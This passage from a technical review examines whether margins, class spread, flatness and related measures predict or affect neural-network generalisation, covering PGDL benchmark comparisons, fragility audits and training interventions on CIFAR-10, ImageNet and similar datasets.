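On the first CIFAR-10 task, dividing the deep-layer margin by a spread turned a useless predictor of generalisation into a good one. This is strong evidence that trained networks differ in scale and that these differences can hide the information in the margins. On average over the eight tasks, normalisation nearly tripled the score at the deep layer and raised it from 11.6 to 17.3 at the first layer.

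The choice of spread to divide by seems to matter much less. Chuang and colleagues report that their k-variance margins did better than the earlier measures in six of the eight tasks, but that count uses the best of several versions in each task. Averaged over the tasks, k-variance and total variance are practically tied at both layers, with 17.4 and 17.3 at the first. The k-variance has the advantage of a proven generalisation bound. The plain logit gap averaged 5.3, and dividing it by the spectral complexity lowered that to 2.4.

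On Fashion-MNIST, every measure in the comparison scored between 0.16 and 2.35. The networks are hard to tell apart because their test accuracies span only about three points. Higher scores are possible, though, since the winning entry in the competition scored 9.2 on this task.

Mouton criticises the studies that came after the competition for not keeping the development tasks apart from the hidden ones, so researchers may have chosen settings that happen to suit these 550 networks. The first-layer k-variance margin scores far lower on the hidden tasks, averaging 7.6 compared with 27.3 on the others. However, the margin divided by the root total variance, which predates the competition by two years, also falls, from 26.1 to 8.5. The hidden tasks therefore seem harder for margins in general, so the drop isn't good evidence of tuning.

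### Where hidden margins fail

Mouton looked for the conditions under which hidden margins fail to predict generalisation. For every network in PGDL, he computed the mean margin, normalised by the square root of the total variance, and measured Kendall's rank correlation between these margins and test accuracy.

The correlation depended heavily on the choice of layer. It averaged 0.51 at the first convolutional layer, 0.42 for the mean over all layers and 0.35 at the last layer, the one nearest to the penultimate feature. The last layer did better on the first CIFAR-10 task, with 0.83 compared with 0.58, but was barely predictive on the CINIC-10 networks with batch normalisation, with 0.11 compared with 0.80. We have no rule for choosing the layer in advance from the network's design.

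The score also depends on how one summarises the margins. On the same 96 networks from the first CIFAR-10 task, a margin divided by the square root of the total variance scored 1.9 in Natekar and Sharma's version, 9.2 in Mouton's (the first-layer mean) and 38.2 in Chuang and colleagues' (the deep-layer median).

Mouton found no single hyperparameter behind the failures, although he had expected one. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, the first-layer margin ranked every pair correctly on Oxford Flowers and on the augmented CIFAR-10 task, but its correlation was 0.08 on Oxford Pets and zero on Fashion-MNIST. When only dropout varied, the correlation was 0.96 on SVHN and −0.53 on Oxford Flowers. When only depth varied, it was 0.96 on the first CIFAR-10 task and −0.50 on Fashion-MNIST. He concludes that success depends on the combination of architecture and dataset, and perhaps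 on interactions between hyperparameters that this method cannot detect.

He also repeated the 2018 regression on PGDL. With the hidden margins of three layers, R² on held-out networks was above 0.93 for three of the tasks, close to the original results, but it was −0.85 for the CINIC-10 networks without normalisation. On the augmented CIFAR-10 task, where the regression had 20 inputs and was fitted to only 21 networks, adding the input margins lowered R² to −2,215. With two statistics per layer instead of five, R² rose to 0.80 on that task and 0.69 on the CINIC-10 task. It stayed below 0.4 on Oxford Pets and Fashion-MNIST, the two tasks with the narrowest ranges of test accuracy.

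### Margins in the directions in which images vary

A margin measured at the input doesn't need any normalisation. All the networks in a task receive the same images, and edits that preserve a network's function, including rescaling each unit separately, cannot move its decision boundary relative to those images. Input margins were still the worst predictors, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.24 and slightly negative values on two tasks, so invariance alone does not make a measure predictive.

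Mouton and colleagues put this down to the directions in which the nearest boundary lies. As in the earlier example of the black border of MNIST digits, the shortest way across the boundary often changes an image in a way that no real image varies. They therefore restricted the search to a few directions:

1. Compute the principal components of the training images, which are the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most.
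2. Keep the first few. A standard rule, which looks for the point where the remaining components stop explaining much variance, chose between three and eight of the 3,072 directions in a colour image.
3. Look for the nearest boundary point that differs from the image only along these directions, using the modified DeepFool search.

The first step of the search is still the logit gap divided by the length of a gradient, but it uses only the part of the gradient that lies along the permitted directions. In the running example, the corner of class A at (4, 2.5) is 1.06 from the boundary, or 1.5 if it can only move horizontally.

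The table compares the average of these constrained margins over up to 5,000 training images with the plain input margin and the normalised margin at the first hidden layer. The values are Kendall correlations with test accuracy.

| Task | Constrained input margin | Plain input margin | First hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
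| CINIC-10, no normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented images | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The constrained margin beat the hidden margin on six of the eight tasks, including Fashion-MNIST, where hidden margins had no predictive value. Its average conditional mutual information score on the four held-out tasks was 27.0, compared with 22.9 for the competition's winning entry. This result is more convincing because those tasks were not used to develop the method. Computing the margins took one or two minutes per network.

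A test of the explanation used later principal components, ten at a time. The correlation with generalisation fell gradually as the components explained less of the variation, and on the first CIFAR-10 task it became negative. The boundary was also much closer in those directions. So a network can classify new photographs well even if its boundaries are very near its training images in directions that hardly occur in real photographs.

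Constrained margins also predict accuracy poorly in some cases. On the first CIFAR-10 task, margin was clearly related to accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relation differed between the two groups, so the margin is less reliable for comparing networks of different depths. On the CINIC-10 networks without normalisation, the correlation reached only 0.4 even with the best number of components, 270. Mouton and colleagues found no networks with a large constrained margin and poor accuracy, or with a small margin and good accuracy. They suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help, even where it doesn't fully determine accuracy.

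Mouton describes a study in which researchers predicted generalisation without using margins or spread. They used a pretrained image generator to make an artificial test set and measured each network's accuracy on it. This method scored an average of 50.9 on the development tasks, higher than any of the measures above, but it doesn't explain anything about the network. The researchers also could not adapt the generator to the two smallest datasets.

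### Changing the training recipe slightly

Every network in PGDL stopped training at roughly the same small loss, so the benchmark can't show whether a measure keeps changing after the network has fitted its data. Zhang and Louis check for this and other kinds of instability in what they call a fragility audit. They change one detail of training, such as the optimiser or the learning rate, and see whether a measure changes far more than the test error.

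Their main example is the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from the input to the output and combines these products. A compensated rescaling leaves every product unchanged, even if each unit is rescaled by its own factor. The path norm is therefore scale-free in the sense used here, and it is among the strongest candidates based on the size of the weights. Zhang and Louis also divide it by the margin on the training data. If that margin is the logit gap, as in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, a compensated rescaling doesn't change this ratio either.

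In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of between 100 and 50,000 images. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer changed steadily in one direction. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as they grew. The test error barely differed between the three recipes. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not make it a better predictor of test error, since the ratio followed the path norm closely.

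The measures also changed during training. With stochastic gradient descent, the network reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs, and the path norm then slowly fell. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network reached 100% after about 114 epochs, and the path norm was still rising. Zhang and Louis suggest that minimising the loss keeps increasing the logits even after the network classifies every training example correctly, and that Adam amplifies this growth while stochastic gradient descent reduces it.

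In another test they gave a growing share of the training images wrong labels, which makes the task harder and raises the test error. Changing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten reversed the direction in which the path norm changed as this share grew. Testing at only one of the learning rates could have led to the wrong conclusion about how the path norm relates to task difficulty.

Different optimisers find different solutions, and Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond when the predictions change. They object only to large swings when the predictions and the test error stay essentially the same. Their comparison between optimisers doesn't prove that the predictions stayed the same, because networks with similar test errors can make different predictions. Their matched learning-rate schedules avoid this problem, because the predictor is the same at every step while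 measures that depend on the size of the weights diverge.

A stable measure doesn't necessarily predict generalisation. In the audit's numerical scores, which compare runs with nearly equal test error, the most stable measures count a network's parameters, so they can't distinguish two networks of the same size. Zhang and Louis also tested a measure from the PAC-Bayes family, which compares the trained weights with a distribution fixed before training. It was less sensitive to the optimiser than the path norm, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10.

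The one measure that ranked the three datasets correctly doesn't use the trained weights, so it can't be used to distinguish good training recipes from bad ones. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, which Zhang and Louis approximate with a simpler statistical model. They recommend looking for measures defined by the function a network computes rather than by its weights. This is consistent with the advantage that Cheng and colleagues found for logits.

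The audit's main results concern weight norms, so they don't show that a feature margin divided by a spread is equally fragile. Such a ratio meets one of the audit's criteria, since rescaling a whole layer doesn't change it. But it could still change after the network classifies every training example correctly, as it did when the running example's rectangles shrank, because the features of each class keep moving closer to their mean. Two networks that stopped at different points in training could therefore have very different ratios and the same test accuracy. For a fair comparison, training would need to stop at a matched point, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, as Zhang and Louis do for some of their comparisons between optimisers.

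## Changing margin or spread on purpose and watching test accuracy

The networks compared in the previous section differ in their training recipes as well as their margins. More dropout, for example, might widen the margins and separately raise accuracy, in which case the margins would predict accuracy without affecting it. To test whether margin or spread affects accuracy, researchers have to change it directly while keeping the architecture, training data and network scale fixed.

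### Penalties that rescaling can satisfy

Adding a penalty to the training loss is a simple way to widen margins or reduce class dispersion. *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (Nguyen, Gamboa et al., 2025) proves that a network can satisfy either penalty without learning anything. The paper defines class margin as the minimum feature margin and class dispersion as the largest distance between two features of a class. By this definition, class A has a dispersion of 2.24.

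The proof multiplies the last hidden layer and the head's bias by a positive number ν, which multiplies both measures by ν without changing any predicted label. With ν = 2, class A's margin rises from 1.06 to 2.12, which lowers a penalty on small margins. With ν = 0.5, its dispersion falls to 1.12, which lowers a penalty on spread. A compensated rescaling has the same effect on both measures and also leaves the ordinary training loss unchanged.

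Nguyen and colleagues use both penalties because one favours a large ν and the other a small one. Their loss penalises features further than δ_v from their class mean and class means closer than δ_d to a decision boundary. Both terms are satisfied only if the mean's distance to the boundary is at least δ_d/δ_v times its distance to the furthest feature. Uniform rescaling can't change the ratio of these distances, which is 2.12 / 1.12 = 1.90 in the running example.

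Rescaling single units can still lower the combined penalty. If the head gives a hidden unit zero weight, shrinking that unit reduces the spread without changing any margin or prediction.

### Choosing the margin and fixing the weights

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, control the scale directly by dividing the logit gap by the length of the input and by the norm of every weight layer, where a layer's norm is the square root of its summed squared weights. A feature margin divides the same gap by ‖w_y − w_j‖, which depends only on the head. If the last hidden layer's weights grow tenfold and the head stays the same, the feature margin grows tenfold but the normalised gap doesn't change.

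The recipe has three steps:

1. Scale every training input to the same length.
2. Train with a squared-error loss whose targets are α for the true class and 0 for the others, so that every logit gap approaches α.
3. After each training step, rescale every layer's weights to a fixed norm.

The third step prevents the network from reaching α by growing its weights. The optimiser that Farhang and colleagues use also keeps each unit's incoming weights at length one, which prevents per-unit rescaling.

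They first reproduced the result of Bartlett and colleagues on 1,000 MNIST digits. A network trained on true labels reached 81% test accuracy, and one trained on random labels reached 8.3%. The accurate network had the larger normalised margins, which are the margins divided by the spectral complexity. They then used the recipe to train the random-label network towards a gap of 100 instead of 10. Its normalised margins then exceeded those of the accurate network, but its test accuracy was still only 10%. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues still holds in this case, but it must be too loose to distinguish the two networks.

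Farhang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with matching margins. In one pair, both networks learned the same 500 digits with the same target gap, but one also learned 1,000 randomly labelled digits. Their margins on the shared digits were almost the same, but test accuracy was 81% without the random labels and 35% with them. This pair doesn't isolate the effect of margin, because the training data differ and wrong labels themselves reduce accuracy.

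Farhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with only five training images. They drew random weights until a network classified all five correctly, then trained a second network by gradient descent to give the same outputs on those images. The two networks had the same training data, architecture, weight norms and margins. Across 1,000 pairs at each width, the two kinds of network still had clearly different average test accuracies at some widths, so the method of finding the weights matters too. It is uncertain how far this result applies to ordinary training sets.

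In a more standard setup, the normalised margin had a clear effect on test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 digits and varied the scale of the initial weights, the target gap with unconstrained weights, or the normalised margin itself. All three changes affected test accuracy, and the three curves nearly coincided when they plotted accuracy against the target gap divided by the product of the norms.

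They explain this with a model of infinitely wide networks whose random weights happen to fit the training data. For a new input, the average output of such networks is proportional to the target gap γ, and the standard deviation is proportional to σ^L, where σ is the scale of the weights and L is the number of layers. A larger normalised margin γ/σ^L therefore makes the random part of the output relatively smaller. Averaging m networks divides the random part by √m, so it should help as much as multiplying the margin by √m. In experiments on telling even digits from odd ones, averages of many small-margin networks matched single networks with large margins, as the model predicts. The model also implies that increasing the margin has diminishing returns, because the random part eventually becomes negligible.

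### Suppressing the clusters

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to separate memorisation from generalisation in time. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Its class clusters began to tighten before accuracy on new sums rose, whereas relative flatness fell only around the start of generalisation.

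Their clustering score resembles CDNV, but it sums the squared deviations within each class instead of averaging them, and then sums over all pairs of classes. For the running example the score is 0.56, eight times the CDNV of 0.069. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each of ten classes, it would be 450,000 times the average CDNV, so scores from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

To test whether clustering is necessary, which timing alone can't show, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewards a high score, meaning loose clusters. The score rose steadily after an initial drop, while training and test accuracy were the same as in ordinary training. The angles between the class means also moved away from the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse.

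Uniform rescaling can't raise this score, but stretching a harmless direction can, as it did with CDNV in the running example. Some of the ResNet's extra spread may lie in such directions. So the experiment is good evidence that a network can generalise with loose clusters, but weaker evidence that spread towards the decision boundary does no harm.

The result also depends on the setup. Of the five penalty strengths that Han and colleagues tried, the largest made training collapse to about 10% accuracy and the three smallest had almost no effect. The remaining one loosened the clusters without lowering accuracy, but the baseline network reached only 78% on new images. When they added image augmentation and adapted the network to small images, accuracy rose to 94% and the same penalty no longer loosened the clusters.

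### Training against relative flatness

Relative flatness measures how sharply the loss curves when one layer's weights change, weighted by the size of those weights. For the head it is

κ = Σ (w_s · w_t) Tr(H_st),

summed over all pairs of classes s and t, including s = t. H_st is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of w_s and w_t, and Tr is the sum of its diagonal. A low κ means a flat solution. For a single example in a two-class network, the formula becomes ‖h‖² p_A p_B ‖w_A − w_B‖², where p_A and p_B are the predicted probabilities. For the corner at (4, 2.5) this is 22.25 × 0.149 × 2 = 6.6.

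A compensated rescaling multiplies ‖h‖² by a² and divides the squared weight difference by a², so κ doesn't change. This avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against ordinary flatness. Han and colleagues add that κ is unaffected by rescaling single neurons, which is true for the units that the chosen layer feeds into. But if the chosen layer is the head, multiplying the first penultimate unit by ten and compensating in the head raises κ from 6.6 to 242.

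*Relative Flatness and Generalization* connects κ to performance on new data through the identity W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h, where A is any matrix. Moving a feature by Ah has the same effect as changing the weights by WA. So if the loss is flat in the weights, it also changes little when the features move slightly. This guarantees good results on new data only if the new features lie close to training features and nearby features have the same label.

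Han and colleagues prove that neural collapse leads to a low κ. If the head's weight vectors are λ times the centred class means, κ is at most about

λ² k³ M⁴ e^(−λM²k/(k−1)),

where k is the number of classes and M the distance from each class mean to the global mean. The number in the exponent is the logit gap, so the bound falls to zero as λ grows. The head's growth is essential here. If the running example collapsed fully, κ would be 2.6, and making the head ten times as large would reduce it to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ without changing a label. Han and colleagues accept that collapse alone doesn't guarantee flatness, and that continued training supplies the growth.

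They then rewarded a high κ during training, which pushes the network towards sharp solutions. Because the reward also pushes the head and the features to grow without limit, they fixed the features at length one and capped the head's norm at 50. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with 78% for ordinary training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 38%, compared with 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose sharply to the level of ordinary training.

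This intervention changed more than flatness. Under the caps, Han and colleagues' formula for κ can't exceed 2,250 with ten classes, and the measured value was 2,210 just before the reward ended. That suggests the network was spreading its probabilities almost evenly over the classes, so the reward also stopped it from becoming confident. When they removed the reward, they also stopped normalising the features, and they used standard regularisation to help the recovery. The experiment shows that forcing a network into sharp solutions does harm, but the 38% on ImageNet shows that a sharp network can still generalise considerably. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging flatter solutions doesn't improve accuracy much.

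### Wider margins for harder classes

Tightening clusters and widening margins can improve accuracy, even though loose clusters may be compatible with good accuracy. Zhu and colleagues began with the uneven accuracy of ImageNet classifiers across classes. A ResNet-50 gets every image right in its best class but only 16% in its worst, even though the classes are balanced. Classes with low accuracy have more widely spread features.

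Before computing the loss, their first change divides each example's logits by a number γ that depends on its true class. A class with twice the γ needs twice the logit gap to reach the same loss. They choose γ from an error bound in which each class contributes r²/γ², where r² is the average squared length of its features. If the average γ is fixed, the sum of these terms is smallest when γ is proportional to r^(2/3). Multiplying all the features by the same factor doesn't change any γ, because only the relative sizes of the classes' features matter.

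This γ depends only weakly on spread, because r² is the squared length of the class mean plus the within-class variance. For class A, the squared length is 29 and the variance is 1.25. Doubling class A's root-mean-square distance to its mean would raise the variance to 5 but raise the class's γ by only about 4% relative to class B's.

The second change penalises pairs of same-class features whose squared distance exceeds twice the average within-class variance. This limit changes with the scale of the features, but shrinking all the features still reduces the excess, so something else has to keep them from shrinking. Networks that fix every feature's length, such as the CLIP models that Zhu and colleagues also tested, prevent shrinking by design. In other networks, weight decay can prevent it by penalising a large head.

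The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues rank the classes by accuracy and call the top third easy and the bottom third hard.

| Training loss | All classes | Easy classes | Hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.9 | 84.5 | 56.7 |
| Same γ for every class | 70.6 | 84.6 | 56.5 |
| Different γ for each class | 72.8 | 85.1 | 60.4 |
| Spread penalty without the limit | 71.6 | 85.0 | 57.6 |
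| Spread penalty with the limit | 72.3 | 85.4 | 58.8 |
| Different γ and spread penalty with the limit | 73.9 | 85.9 | 61.9 |

The rescaling argument predicts the result in the second row. Dividing all logits by the same number adds nothing, because the head can undo it by scaling up its weights. Different values of γ move the boundaries relative to the classes, which larger weights can't reverse.

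With the full method, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet reached 74.2% accuracy instead of 71.7%, and 55.9% instead of 52.6% on the hard classes. The difference in spread between easy and hard classes kept growing during ordinary training, and the method made it smaller. Since both margin and spread changed, we can't tell from these gains which change mattered.

Freezing the features comes closer to isolating the margin, because the spread can't change. Zhu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled images and trained only a new head on ImageNet, using the class-wise γ. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.4%, with gains of 2.0 points on the hard classes and 0.6 on the easy ones.

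They also report that the average gap between the true-class and runner-up probabilities rose from 0.158 to 0.373 with the full method. This is weaker evidence of wider margins, because scaling up the head's weights also makes probabilities more extreme.

### Combining compactness with distance to the boundary

Nguyen and colleagues tested their two penalties separately and together, using a ResNet-18 with 128 penultimate features. The accuracies below are for images without added noise, and the ordinary network's accuracy comes from their main comparison.

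| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.73 | 95.69 |
| With distance to the boundary | 92.25 | 95.98 |
| With compactness | 93.43 | 96.15 |
| With both | 94.01 | 96.64 |

The penalty on distance to the boundary did little alone, and the two penalties together did best, as expected from the rescaling argument. Every row with a penalty also includes a small penalty on the length of the class means, which limits the scale. The table doesn't include variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

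The main aim was accuracy on noisy images. The full method adds noise to copies of the training images and pulls the copies' features towards the class mean of the originals. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, it reached 89.4% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training and 89.0% for ordinary training on clean and noisy images together, so most of the improvement comes from training on noisy images. The method kept its accuracy on clean images at 92.67%, whereas training on clean and noisy images together lowered it to 91.48%.

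Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove that compact classes stay compact on new data. They bound the chance that a new feature falls outside a sphere around its class mean, but two terms of the bound don't shrink as the training set grows. The bound is below 100% only if the sphere's radius is more than 1.4 times the length of the longest feature, which is too large to show that the class stays compact.

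### Sharpness as a measure of compression

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, argue that sharpness measures how strongly a network compresses small differences between inputs, and only indirectly how well it generalises. They define sharpness as the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Their argument runs as follows:

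1. If the network fits its training targets exactly under a squared-error loss, the sharpness equals the average squared sensitivity of its outputs to the weights.
2. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. The outputs' sensitivity to W is therefore their sensitivity to the product Wx, times the length of x.
3. The outputs' sensitivity to x itself is at most their sensitivity to Wx, times the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.
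4. Low sharpness therefore limits how much the outputs can change when the input moves, unless W is large or the inputs are short.

A compensated rescaling can change the sharpness and W but not the outputs' sensitivity to the input. Chen and colleagues show that versions of sharpness unaffected by rescaling also bound this sensitivity. Among 181 pretrained vision transformers, networks with lower sharpness generally had less sensitive outputs, but only after they adjusted both measures for scale. Relative flatness did not correlate significantly with compression in their tests.

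This kind of compression concerns small changes around one input, whereas class dispersion concerns all the images in a class. Chen and colleagues extend the bound to penultimate features, but their extension divides by the smallest factor by which the head can stretch a vector. That factor is zero when there are more features than classes, as in a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes, so the bound is infinite and does not limit how spread out the features are.

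The argument does apply to margins measured at the input. Under a squared-error loss the targets fix the logit gaps, so when the outputs are less sensitive to the input, the estimated boundary is further from each training image. But plain input margins were the worst predictors in Mouton's comparison. Chen and colleagues found that sharpness correlated more strongly with compression than with the generalisation gap, and that lower sharpness didn't always come with better test accuracy. They suggest that low sensitivity to the input helps when new images differ from the training images by something like random noise, and can hurt when the classes differ only in small details.
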